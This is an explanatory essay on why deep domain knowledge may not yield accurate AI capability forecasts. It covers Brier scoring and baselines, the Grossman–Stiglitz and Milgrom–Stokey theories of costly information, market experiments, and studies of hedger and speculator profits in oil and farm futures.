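# Why deep domain knowledge may fail to become forecasting accuracy for AI capabilities

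## What domain knowledge is and how forecasting accuracy is measured

AI capability forecasting means predicting what AI systems will be able to do, and by when. The people who build or study these systems may not forecast them well, even though they are the obvious people to ask, because research on human judgment suggests that people who know a subject deeply do not always put good probabilities on its future. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI system that makes forecasts, states that even subject-matter experts often forecast poorly in their own area.

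That claim is disputed, and for AI it remains an open question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists which forecasters best predict AI progress among the questions researchers still need to track, and the existing scored comparisons have mixed results. *AIA Forecaster* also notes that a person who forecasts superbly in one domain does not necessarily do so in another, so a strong record on elections and wars does not guarantee accurate forecasts about AI.

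The problem is partly that people confuse understanding a system, having non-public information about it, and accurately estimating the probability of what it will do. For example, forecasters might be asked whether any AI model will exceed a given score on a maths test by the end of the year. A university researcher may understand why models break down on long proofs. A salesperson at an AI company may have seen an unpublished test result without knowing how the model achieved it. A retired civil servant may have neither advantage but a good sense of how often promised deadlines are met. The salesperson's information could settle the question, but the researcher's understanding probably could not, because knowing why models fail is not enough to determine when they will stop failing.

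### Who the forecasters are

The researcher in that example is a domain expert, someone with specialist training or work experience in the field a question is about. The salesperson is an insider, someone who has non-public information because of where they work. Anyone who forecasts only from public information is an outsider, skilled or not, so most university researchers are both domain experts and outsiders. An engineer who trains models at an AI company is both a domain expert and an insider, so when the engineer's forecast turns out well, it is hard to tell whether expertise or inside information helped. An insider's advantage ends when the company publishes the information.

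A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys the same group of domain experts and superforecasters over time. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel has more than 330 computer scientists, AI industry experts, economists and policy specialists, plus 60 superforecasters, some of whom earned the title in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. An economist on the panel has domain knowledge for a question about AI and wages, but little for one about a coding test.

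The word "expert" can also refer to forecasting skill. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), the "expert forecasters" are ten people hired by the forecasting site Metaculus who had done well on past questions and tournaments. They count as experts because of their record of accuracy, so they are much closer to superforecasters than to domain experts.

Two more groups come from futures markets, where people agree now on the price of something they will deliver or receive later. A hedger uses futures to reduce a business risk, as an oil producer does by fixing a price for next year's oil. A speculator has no such business and takes on price risk to profit from "the successful anticipation of price movements", in the words of the *Futures Glossary* of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. An oil producer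 knows wells, pipelines and customers, while the speculator on the other side of the trade may have no experience in the oil business. Futures markets therefore let researchers compare the profits and losses of people who know a business with those of people who only forecast its prices. In an efficient market, according to the CFTC, traders cannot expect to beat the market consistently unless they get information earlier or more cheaply than others.

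### The Brier score and calibration

A forecast of 70% allows for the event and for its absence, so one outcome cannot show it to be simply right or wrong. Scoring it takes a measure of distance. The usual one is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

(p − o)²

Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecaster who said 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and one who said 10% scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. If it doesn't happen, the forecaster who said 10% gets the better score.

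| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Someone who answers 50% to every yes/no question scores 0.25 on each, so 0.25 is the score for pure guessing. A forecaster's overall score is the average across many questions.

The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that existing schemes tempted forecasters into "playing the system", stating something other than what they expected because it scored better. Squared error removes the temptation. Take a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70%. Saying so gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Rounding up to certainty gives 0.30, and retreating to 50% gives 0.25. More generally, if the true chance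 is q, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Nobody can avoid the first term, which reflects the unpredictability of the event itself. The second is the forecaster's own error, and it is zero only when p equals q. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". (Brier added up the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so the original score runs from 0 to 2 and the 1950 figures are double the modern ones.)

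Counting right and wrong answers can miss differences in forecast quality that the Brier score captures. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an event with a true chance of 60%, which Alice puts at 60% and Bob at 100%. If they have to answer yes or no, both say yes, and both are right 60% of the time. But Alice's expected Brier score is 0.24, which is better than Bob's 0.40.

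Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70% of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely occur. Brier checked this on 85 rain forecasts. It rained 7% of the time when forecasters gave less than a 20% chance of rain, which is consistent with good calibration, but only half the time when they gave 80% or more.

Accurate forecasting requires both calibration and what meteorologists call resolution, the ability to tell, for example, wet days from dry ones. In a place where it rains three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which day to carry an umbrella. The Brier score reflects both calibration and resolution, so two equally calibrated people can get very different scores.

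### Why a score needs a baseline

If an event happens one time in fifty, a forecaster who always says "2%" will average a Brier score of about 0.02, which looks excellent, without knowing anything else about the subject. The *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, a reference site from the World Meteorological Organization's verification specialists, distinguishes accuracy, which is how close forecasts are to outcomes, from skill, which is how much more accurate they are than some unskilled reference forecast. This reference, or baseline, forecast is a mechanical rule such as "no change" or "the long-run average".

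Brier's paper gives an example of ten rain forecasts that scored 0.19 on the original scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42. The usual skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to this baseline score, here 1 − 0.19/0.42, or about 0.55. Zero means no improvement on the baseline, and a negative number means the forecaster did worse.

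The choice of baseline matters a good deal when scoring AI forecasts. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* explains that the Forecasting Research Institute scored its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament against two baselines, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. On a test where the best AI score climbs twenty points a year, a forecaster can beat the no-change baseline with little more than knowledge of last year's results, but needs some idea of when the trend will change to beat the other.

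Baselines also help when groups have answered different questions. ForecastBench, a running comparison of AI systems and people, gave its superforecasters a fixed list of questions in mid-2024 and has since scored AI systems on other questions, adjusting for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* calls this comparison partly extrapolated. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a stake in the ranking, but the point is sound and applies equally to comparing a domain expert who answers only familiar questions with a generalist who answers everything.

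Luck also affects forecasting scores. Suppose every question has a true chance of 60%, and a perfect forecaster says 60% each time while a rival says 70%. The rival gets the better score 38% of the time over ten independent questions, and 24% of the time over fifty. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* describes its Brier scores as extremely noisy in categories with fewer than 20 questions, and small gaps between groups of people deserve the same suspicion.

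### Scores, profits and public predictions

Evidence on forecasters includes scored probabilities, trading profits, and public predictions checked after their target dates had passed. A forecaster who does well on one of these measures may not do well on another.

Profit depends on the price as well as the forecast. On a prediction market, a contract pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 50 cents implies a chance of about 50%. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an event with a true chance of 60%, a price of 50 cents and a forecaster who says 90%. The forecaster is off by 30 points and the market by only 10. But the forecaster still profits by paying 50 cents for a contract worth 60 cents on average, because the forecast and the true chance are both above the price.

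A forecaster can also be more accurate than the market and still lose money by betting poorly. In another of their examples, three outcomes have true chances of 5%, 10% and 85%. Market prices imply 10%, 89% and 1%, while the forecaster says 61%, 39% and 0%. Both are badly wrong, but the forecaster is slightly less so by the Brier score. A trader who bets only on the widest gap between forecast and price buys the first outcome at 10 cents, when it is worth 5, and loses money on average. Gu and colleagues prove that if the trader instead trades every outcome in proportion to the gap between forecast and price, greater accuracy than the market gives a positive expected profit, provided the market is deep enough to absorb the trades. In the example, the gain comes from selling the second outcome at 89 cents.

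Exchange rules can also distort profits. In the 2020 US election, the betting exchange PredictIt had caps and high fees, and some of its contracts traded below their maximum of $1.00. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) attributes the profit available on those contracts to the exchange's rules rather than to better forecasting. In contests where the result was in doubt, PredictIt's prices were more accurate than the forecast from the polling site FiveThirtyEight. A forecaster who agrees with the market earns almost nothing, however accurate both are. A hedger may be content to lose money on futures in order to remove a risk.

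Yang and colleagues ran the comparison on AI models, which let them give every forecaster the same news and market prices. Across 1,367 events, three quarters of them in sport, GPT-5 had the best Brier score of the five featured models. It scored 0.184 against the market's 0.187, a gap well within the margin of error, and betting on its forecasts returned 94 cents for each dollar staked. Grok-4 came second on the Brier score and fourth on returns, while Claude Sonnet 4 came third on the Brier score and first on calibration.

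Public predictions are the loosest measure of forecasting accuracy. They often come without a probability, so they can only be scored as right or wrong, which hides differences in confidence between forecasters who gave the same answer. The forecaster also chooses the topic, timing and wording. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes consistency (whether a forecast matches what the forecaster thinks) from quality (whether it matches what happens) and value (whether it helps anyone decide). A chief executive who names a date on stage may not believe it, in which case a miss reveals little about the executive's judgment.

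A forecast's quality can also differ from its value. The WMO site describes a weather model that predicts thunderstorms in a region but puts them in the wrong spots. The model scores badly by most measures, but a human forecaster may find it very useful. Similarly, a researcher who correctly predicts that a technique will work but gets the year wrong can score badly and still provide a useful forecast. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is accurate but has little value.

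### How an AI capability becomes a question

Forecasting accuracy can be measured only on questions that somebody can settle. Metaculus tells its question writers that "When will the United States collapse?" is a poor question, and that it is better to ask for the country's score in a named report for a named year. "When will AI match a good mathematician?" is also a poor question. To make it scorable, a question writer picks a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems), a threshold score, a date and a rule for deciding what counts.

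Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* has all of these. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 293 people forecast the question, which resolved No. Forecasters listed a recent score of 49% as a reason to expect Yes. On the other side, one forecaster put the benchmark's error rate at about 10%, and another noted that the rules did not allow the use of tools. If a tenth of the answer key were wrong, a flawless solver would score around 90%, only five points above the threshold. Forecasting this question well took knowledge of the test as well as knowledge of AI, and someone can know a lot about AI but little about the test.

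Forecasters can also disagree about how a question should be settled. In *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025*, a market on the play-money site Manifold, traders disagreed about whether a new model could count if it was tested on the most recent olympiad after the event, using problems it had not seen. One trader thought this was fair in spirit but conceded that a strict reading of the "before the IMO" clauses would not allow it yet. The price was about 81% at the time, and it reflected both traders' beliefs about AI and their guesses about the ruling. Good Judgment considers any probability attached to a badly framed question worthless.

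Forecasters have no track record on when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* therefore recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with separate accuracy records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. These tournaments cannot show how well accuracy on such milestones predicts accuracy about AGI until some of the long-range forecasts come due.

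## The Grossman–Stiglitz argument about costly information

People who know more may have no advantage over others, even if they make no errors of judgment. Information takes money or time to get, but if a market price already reflects it, everyone else can learn it from the price for free. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) worked out how much advantage remains for people who acquire the information themselves. Their result is about profits and depends on a price that everyone can see, so it doesn't show that expertise is useless for forecasting.

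### The paradox

If the price of wheat reflected everything anyone could find out about the harvest, a trader who paid for crop surveys would do no better than one who just looked at the price, so nobody would pay. But if nobody pays, the price contains no information about the crop, and the first trader to buy a survey can profit from it, so neither situation can last.

Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that prices cannot fully reflect information that is costly to collect. Prices have to leave out enough of it for the people who collect it to recover their costs by trading on it. Grossman and Stiglitz called this "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". They were arguing against the economist Eugene Fama's efficient markets hypothesis, which holds that prices fully reflect all available information. Its supporters knew that free information was a sufficient condition for the hypothesis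 to be true, and Grossman and Stiglitz argued that it was also a necessary one.

### The model

The model has a safe asset and a risky one. The risky asset's payoff, u, has two parts:

u = θ + ε

A trader can pay a cost c to learn θ in advance, but nobody can do the same for ε. For a wheat contract, θ might be the current state of the crop, which a survey can measure, and ε the effect of weather between now and the harvest.

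All traders start out the same, and each decides whether to pay to see θ. Those who pay are called informed traders. The rest see only the price, but they know from long experience how prices and payoffs tend to be related. Every trader is risk-averse and gets utility −e^(−aW) from final wealth W, where a larger a means a stronger dislike of risk. (Utility is always negative, and closer to zero is better.) All the random quantities are normally distributed.

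An informed trader buys this many units:

(θ − RP) / (aσ²)

P is the price, R is the return on the safe asset, and σ² is the variance of ε, the unlearnable part of the payoff (its average squared distance from its mean). The trader buys more when the expected payoff is further above the cost of buying, and less when risk aversion or σ² is larger. An uninformed trader follows the same rule but estimates the payoff from the price, and buys more cautiously because that estimate is less certain.

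If that were all, the uninformed could work out θ exactly from the price. What stops them is that the supply of the asset, x, also varies at random and they can't see it. A high price might mean that the crop is good or that few people happened to be selling. Grossman and Stiglitz show that the price reveals only this mixture:

w = θ − (aσ²/λ)(x − average x)

λ is the fraction of traders who pay for information. The second term is the error in an outsider's inference from the price. It shrinks as λ grows, because buying by more informed traders makes the price respond more to θ relative to random changes in supply.

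### How many traders pay

If informed traders are better off than uninformed ones, more people pay for information, the price reflects more of it, and the advantage shrinks. If informed traders are worse off, some stop paying. This continues until both groups have the same expected utility.

Paying c makes a trader worse off by a factor of e^(ac). Knowing θ makes the trader better off because the payoff becomes less uncertain. Call the variance of the payoff V₁ for someone who knows θ and V₂ for someone who knows only the price. The ratio of informed to uninformed utility is then e^(ac) × √(V₁/V₂). Setting it to 1 gives:

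V₂/V₁ = e^(2ac)

Someone who knows θ still faces the unlearnable part, so V₁ = σ². Someone who reads the price faces that plus whatever part of θ the price doesn't reveal. Let h be the hidden share, and let n be the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε, so that a large n means the information is worth a lot. Then V₂/V₁ = 1 + nh, and so:

h = (e^(2ac) − 1)/n

Suppose n = 1, so the learnable and unlearnable parts matter equally. If ac = 0.05, then h is about 0.11, so 11% of the learnable signal is missing from the price. If ac = 0.2, about 49% is missing. If ac is above roughly 0.35, nobody pays to learn θ, and the price contains no information about it.

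A trader with $200,000 and a relative risk aversion of 2, a common assumption in economics, has an a of 0.00001 per dollar, so ac is 0.05 for information costing $5,000 and 0.2 for information costing $20,000. The price omits much less of the signal when traders are richer. If everyone in the market had $20 million and the same relative risk aversion, the price would omit only about 0.1% of the signal from the $5,000 survey.

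The formula doesn't include the amount of random supply. More random supply makes the price harder to read, but it also makes information more valuable, so more traders pay for it, and the two effects cancel exactly. If 29% of traders pay, doubling the typical swing in supply raises the figure to 58% and leaves the hidden share unchanged.

Without some randomness in supply, though, the model has no equilibrium if information is cheap enough to be worth buying when nobody else has it. With fixed supply, a few informed traders would be enough to make the price reveal θ perfectly, so each of them would want to stop paying for information. If they all stopped, buying it would be worthwhile again. As the randomness in supply approaches zero, trade shrinks toward nothing, because traders with almost identical beliefs have little reason to trade.

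### The no-trade theorem

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, reached a more extreme result with a different argument. They asked whether a grain trader who gets a private crop report halfway through the season should speculate on it. They proved that if traders have already made every deal that suits their needs and agree on how to interpret evidence, new private information gives them no reason to trade, because anyone willing to take the other side of a bet must know something too.

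Their example is a bet between two people, here called Ann and Ben. A hidden number from 1 to 5 affects the chance of some event.

| Hidden number | Chance of this number | Chance of the event if it comes up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% |
| 2 | 20% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 75% |
| 5 | 25% | 20% |

Ann learns only whether the number is "1 or 2", "3 or 4", or 5. Ben learns only whether it is 1, "2 or 3", or "4 or 5". They can bet a dollar at even odds, Ann on the event and Ben against it. Suppose the number is 3. Ann knows it is 3 or 4, so she puts the chance of the event at two thirds. Ben knows the number is 2 or 3, so he puts the chance at one third, and both want the bet.

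Now suppose each considers when the other would accept. Ben would refuse on a 1, because the event is then 80% likely. So if Ann has seen "1 or 2" and Ben accepts, the number must be 2, which is bad for Ann, and she should refuse. Similarly, Ben should refuse on "4 or 5", because Ann would never accept on a 5. Both then accept only on a 3, where the event is exactly 50% likely. Neither expects to gain, so both decline if they dislike risk even slightly.

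The theorem requires everyone to know that the trade suits everyone, to know that everyone else knows it, and so on. Milgrom and Stokey also show that if markets reopen after the private reports arrive, the change in prices "swamps" each trader's own report, so a trader who has seen the change no longer needs the report. They end by asking why anyone would gather information in such a market.

In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, traders can profit from collecting information because the supply of the asset is random. Some people must trade for reasons other than information, such as hedging a risk, selling shares to buy a house, or enjoying a gamble. They accept slightly worse prices on average, which repays the people who collect information.

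Real traders may not reason as far as the theorem requires. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow’s Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that the theorem assumes traders can already calculate the equilibrium price, which removes any need to explain how information gets into prices.

Breugem (2026), in *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise*, argues that prices can hide information even without "noise", which is economists' word for trading for reasons other than information. Exponential utility, which Grossman and Stiglitz assumed, is a special case. It makes the price an average of traders' log-odds, and log-odds add when people pool independent evidence. Other preferences produce a different kind of average, which loses some of the information. For example, if three equally rich traders with logarithmic utility start from even odds and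 use only their own evidence, the price is the plain average of their probabilities. If each says 60%, the price is 60 cents and their pooled evidence implies 77%. If one says 98% and the others 41%, the pooled evidence implies 96%, but the price is still 60 cents, so nobody can tell from the price which case they are in.

Breugem's preliminary paper also reports that information stays hidden, and trade continues, when traders do learn from the price. This is hard to reconcile with Milgrom and Stokey's theorem, which covers every risk-averse preference. The traders' gains in Breugem's market add up to zero, but each trader would take on risk only if they expected a gain. The averaging result seems reliable only for traders who ignore some of the information in the price, and there are probably plenty of those.

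### What the theory predicts about accuracy

In the Grossman–Stiglitz model, informed traders earn more than uninformed ones before the cost of information, but after that cost the two groups are equally well off, allowing for risk. A study that found specialists earning no more than other traders after costs would therefore be consistent with the theory, and wouldn't show that the specialists' forecasts were poor.

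Informed traders always forecast the payoff more accurately than uninformed traders. The table shows each trader's average squared error, a measure like the Brier score, with n = 1 and the unlearnable variance set to 1.

| Cost of information (ac) | Informed trader | Outsider who reads the price | Outsider who ignores the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.49 | 2.00 |

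An outsider who reads the market price, without paying for the information, gets 89% of the possible improvement when information is cheap and about half when it is expensive. This is the strongest argument for expecting skilled outsiders to come close to specialists, and it does not assume any flaw in the specialists.

The Grossman–Stiglitz model also can't explain why domain experts might forecast less accurately than outsiders. It assumes that someone who pays for information sees θ exactly and knows precisely how much uncertainty remains, so better information leads to a better forecast.

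The benefit of knowing θ also depends on n. If the learnable part is small compared with the unlearnable part, for example when n = 0.1, knowing θ cuts the squared error only from 1.10 to 1.00. A researcher who understands language models very well might still have little advantage in predicting the month of a breakthrough if most of the uncertainty is about things nobody yet knows.

### Informed traders in experiments

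In laboratory markets, researchers know exactly what each trader knows, which is rarely possible in real ones. In the experiments reported in *An experimental analysis of information acquisition in prediction markets* (Page and Siemroth, 2017), traders bought too much information. On average, informed traders lost money after subtracting the cost of their information, and the losses did not shrink over time. But the more information traders bought, the closer prices came to the asset's true value. The buyers did worse than the theory predicts, and their purchases gave everyone who could see the price a better forecast. Page and Siemroth suggest that this overspending helps explain why prediction markets forecast well.

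In *“J”-shaped returns to timing advantage in access to information*, Huber gave traders free information at five levels. The best informed learned the asset's value first, and each lower level learned it one trading period after the level above. In 16 markets with 260 students, the best informed earned the most, but in all three versions of the experiment the middle group earned less than the least informed.

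Huber attributes this to trend reversals. When a rising value turns down, the best informed traders sell. The least informed are still working from old, low values, so they also sell, by luck, while the middle group buys near the peak and loses money. More information led to lower profit in this case, but the middle group's estimates of the asset's value should still be more accurate than those of the least informed, because its information is fresher.

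Huber's traders also ignored the no-trade logic. Everyone knew who had better information, so all but the best informed should have stayed out, yet they all traded. Each version had only five or six markets, so the exact pattern of returns is less certain than the volume of trade.

Experiments differ widely in how much an outsider can learn from a price. Page and Siemroth (2021), in *How much information is incorporated in financial asset prices?*, estimated that prices reflected almost all public information but less than half of private information. Shachat and Srinivasan (2022), in *Informational Price Cascades and Non-Aggregation of Asymmetric Information in Experimental Asset Markets*, ran markets in which prices were uncorrelated with true values. Those prices weren't very volatile, so an outsider would have had no obvious warning that they were uninformative.

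### When there is no price to read

Most questions about AI capabilities have no liquid market. Prediction markets cover some of them, but these are often thin. Without a price to learn from, outsiders have a squared error twice that of an informed trader (the last column of the table), instead of 11% higher. So the theory gives more reason to expect better-informed people to forecast better about AI than in liquid markets.

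The forces that even out rewards are also missing. An engineer who sees an unreleased model's test results gets them as part of the job, at the employer's expense, and no competitors buy the same results and erode the advantage. But the engineer isn't rewarded for turning the results into a careful probability, whereas a careless trader loses money.

Grossman and Stiglitz also assume that uninformed traders learn what prices mean by repeatedly observing them and the payoffs that follow. A wheat trader can do that over many harvests. But an AI system reaches a particular threshold for the first time only once, so prices would be harder to interpret even in an active market on that event.

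A sponsor can create a market on AI questions where none would otherwise arise. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (2024) studies prediction markets that use a market scoring rule, under which traders earn money for moving the price closer to the truth. The sponsor's money rewards informed traders, as the losses of people who trade for other reasons would in an ordinary market. According to the paper, prices in most such markets may still fail to reach the true value if signals are too costly or unavailable, though some contracts can be designed to avoid this.

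Where there is no market price, outsiders get information by talking to people and reading what they publish, which also creates a free-rider problem. *Costly Information Acquisition, Social Networks and Asset Prices* (Halim, Riyanto and Roy, 2017) reports an experiment in which traders who could share signals with their neighbors bought fewer signals themselves. Prices reflected more of the information traders had, but they were no more accurate because traders had gathered less information.

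Someone looking for a good AI forecaster also has to work out whom to trust, much as investors do when choosing a fund manager. *Efficiently Inefficient Markets for Assets and Asset Management* (Gârleanu and Pedersen, 2018) adds fund managers to the Grossman–Stiglitz model, along with a cost of finding out which managers are informed. Informed managers then beat the market after fees, because otherwise investors wouldn't search for them. Uninformed managers underperform after fees.

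Some very liquid prices do respond to AI news, but they aren't direct forecasts of AI capabilities. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied US government bond yields around 30 major model release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which the median Metaculus forecast for general AI moved earlier. Yields seem to have started moving before release day, when some outside experts already had access to some of the models.

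The direction of a change in yields is hard to interpret. In the simplest economic model, expecting AI to speed up growth should raise yields, because people who expect to be richer save less. Expecting a catastrophe should raise them too. A fall would then suggest that investors expected less growth or thought an extreme outcome less likely. But yields could also fall because AI's gains go to wealthy households that save a lot, or because AI improves the government's finances and makes its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but that they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. An outsider can't use a bond yield to infer the chance that some model will pass 85% on a maths test by December.

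## What hedgers and speculators earn in futures markets

In some futures markets, hedgers lose money on their contracts and speculators gain, even though hedgers know the underlying business and speculators usually don't. The economists John Maynard Keynes, in 1930, and John Hicks, in 1939, argued that hedgers lose because they pay speculators to take on risk. If they are right, these losses don't show that knowing a business is no help in forecasting its prices.

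Suppose an oil producer correctly thinks next year's price is equally likely to be $62 or $82 a barrel, an average of $72. The producer couldn't repay the bank at $62, so it sells futures at $70 to fix the price in advance. The futures gain $8 a barrel if oil ends at $62 and lose $12 if it ends at $82. The producer therefore loses an average of $2 a barrel on the futures, even though its forecast was perfect and it expected this average loss.

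The speculator who buys those futures at $70 earns the $2 without needing a forecast as good as the hedger's. A speculator who wrongly expected an average of $71 would also have bought at $70 and made just as much, so someone who judged that speculator and the hedger by their profits would pick the worse forecaster.

The $2 is a risk premium, the average payment a trader earns for bearing a risk that others want to shed. When most hedgers sell futures, as oil producers do, they push the futures price below the expected later price, a pattern Keynes called normal backwardation. When most hedgers buy, as airlines do to fix their fuel costs, they push the futures price above the expected later price, and speculators earn the premium by selling. If enough speculators compete for the $2, they bid the futures price up to $72 and the premium disappears.

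### Oil traders, 1993 to 1997

The CFTC makes brokers report the daily positions of large traders, but normally publishes only weekly totals for broad groups. Dewally, Ederington and Fernando (2009), in *Determinants of Trading Profits of Individual Futures Traders*, obtained the individual records for crude oil, gasoline and heating oil futures from June 1993 to March 1997. They kept the 382 traders who held a position on at least 100 days and made at least 50 trades. The US Department of Energy helped them sort these traders into eleven types by line of business, without revealing which trader each record belonged to.

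For each day, they multiplied a trader's position by the change in price and divided by the value of the contracts held. A return of −4% a year therefore means a loss of 4% of the value of the oil under contract, not 4% of the trader's cash, because a futures trader puts down only a deposit.

The yearly figures below are each type's average daily result, compounded, before trading costs. The last column gives the share of each type's positions that were on the same side of the market, buying or selling, as hedgers overall.

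| Trader type | Number of traders | Average profit per year | Share on hedgers' side |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Likely hedgers** | | | |
| Refiners | 57 | −3.2% | 60% |
| Producers without refineries | 14 | −5.0% | 60% |
| Marketers, distributors and pipelines | 22 | −1.5% | 58% |
| Large consumers, mostly airlines | 6 | −2.4% | 51% |
| Commercial banks | 16 | −9.5% | 57% |
| **Likely speculators** | | | |
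| Energy traders | 14 | +2.9% | 50% |
| Hedge funds | 72 | +15.2% | 22% |
| Individuals | 28 | +2.6% | 41% |
| **Others** | | | |
| Investment banks | 19 | +0.5% | 50% |
| Market makers and floor traders | 69 | −8.9% | 41% |
| Unclassified | 65 | −3.9% | 58% |

Likely hedgers averaged −3.8% a year and likely speculators +10.4%. When Dewally and colleagues pooled each group's positions, giving large traders more weight, the figures were −4.3% and +8.2%. In a June 2013 version of the paper, the figures were −4.2% for hedgers and +17.8% for hedge funds, according to LeCompte's summary in *Commodity Futures Trading Success Factors*.

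Hedge funds earned nearly all of the speculators' profit, making almost 13% a year after deducting $15 per contract for trading costs. Energy traders and individuals also speculated, but their gains were too small to distinguish from zero. Among the hedgers, only refiners and commercial banks had losses that chance would rarely produce. Dewally and colleagues had thought marketers and pipeline companies especially well placed to observe orders, flows and inventories. These companies lost the least of the five hedger types, and their pooled position made a small gain that chance could explain.

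### Payment for risk or better forecasting

Michael Hartzmark, an economist who studied similar CFTC records from 1977 to 1981, had concluded that luck determined traders' results. Dewally and colleagues found somewhat more consistency. Of their 382 traders, 35 had profits that passed the usual 5% test of significance, compared with about 19 expected by chance. Among 224 traders active in both halves of the period, the correlation between first-half and second-half profits was 0.14, so earlier profits accounted for only about 2% of the variation in later ones.

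Consistent profits could come from forecasting skill or from a steady willingness to take on other people's risk. To tell these apart, Dewally and colleagues first checked whether hedgers move prices. They found that, as Keynes and Hicks predicted, futures prices tended to fall after hedgers as a group had bought more than they had sold, and to rise after hedgers had sold more than they had bought.

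They then measured how often each trader was on the same side as hedgers as a whole (last column of the table). Hedge funds were only 22% of the time, far less than any other type. A trader who took the opposite side three quarters of the time earned about 23 percentage points a year more than one who took the same side three quarters of the time.

The last step was to compare speculators with hedgers who had taken the same side equally often. Speculators had been about 14 points a year ahead, and with this adjustment the gap vanished. So did the hedge funds' advantage. Hedgers who happened to stand opposite most other hedgers also did better than the rest. An airline that buys heating oil futures is an example of how this could happen, because refiners are selling the same contracts in much larger amounts. The airline could collect a premium without having any opinion about the price of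 oil. (The six large consumers in the sample lost a little on average, but six is too few to test the idea.)

Dewally and colleagues conclude that speculators as a group profited by absorbing risk, and they found no systematic difference in information between speculators and hedgers. Their evidence is also consistent with hedgers simply having been wrong about oil prices. Gains and losses in futures cancel out, and the likely hedgers held 53% of the contracts, so traders who took the other side would have profited from the hedgers' mistakes. The study's measure of agreement with hedgers would have reflected this equally well. The study does make it unlikely that hedge funds had some further edge, but it doesn't show whether hedgers knowingly accepted bad prices or mistook them for good ones.

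Two other results bear on the value of information. Market makers, who quote prices to everyone else and can watch orders arrive, lost 8.9% a year on the positions they held overnight. Dewally and colleagues attribute this to trades with better-informed customers. Market makers presumably recover the loss from the gap between their buying and selling prices, which the data don't include. Larger traders did no better than smaller ones. Dewally and colleagues had expected them to, because spending $100,000 on research makes more sense for a trader with 10,000 contracts than for one with 100.

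The published version, *Determinants of Trader Profits in Commodity Futures Markets* (Dewally, Ederington and Fernando, 2013), adds that buyers of futures earned more when inventories were low and prices volatile. This gives some support to the risk explanation, since holding oil futures is riskiest at those times.

### Farm commodities, 2000 to 2009

If speculators earn a premium just for taking the other side of hedgers' trades, a trader with no forecasting skill should be able to collect it. *Returns to Traders and Existence of a Risk Premium* (Aulerich, Irwin and Garcia, 2010) examines commodity index traders, who come close to this case because they buy futures in a fixed basket of commodities and hold them whatever they think of the price. Their holdings grew enormously after 2003, in markets where commercial hedgers were almost always net sellers.

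Aulerich and colleagues used the CFTC's daily position records to measure traders' gains and losses in 12 agricultural markets between January 2000 and September 2009. Index traders lost $6.9 billion overall, with losses in nine of the 12 markets. Large speculators gained $7.9 billion. Commercial traders, the category meant to contain hedgers, lost $698 million, and small traders lost $366 million.

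The commercial traders nearly broke even over the period, with daily gains totaling $775.2 billion and daily losses totaling $775.9 billion. Their net loss was not statistically different from zero. They made money in seven markets and lost money in five, with the largest loss in soybeans. The index traders' losses equaled about 87% of the large speculators' gains.

Eight of the 12 commodities rose in price by more than half over the period, yet index traders lost money, and much of the reason is timing. In corn, their holdings peaked at about 450,000 contracts in May 2008. The price reached a record $7.60 a bushel in early July and then fell to around $3, and index traders lost about $7.5 billion in five months. When Aulerich and colleagues divided each month's profit by the money invested, the average return was almost exactly zero, so most of the dollar loss came from how much money index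 traders had invested when prices fell.

Aulerich and colleagues see little evidence of a risk premium in these figures. They suggest that speculators may have competed it away, or that the roles had reversed, with index traders so eager to buy that commercial firms were doing them a service by selling. In the later published version, *Who Wins and Who Loses?*, Moran, Irwin and Garcia (2020) call the result the opposite of what normal backwardation predicts. Aulerich and colleagues concede that a premium could still exist if it switches between positive and negative.

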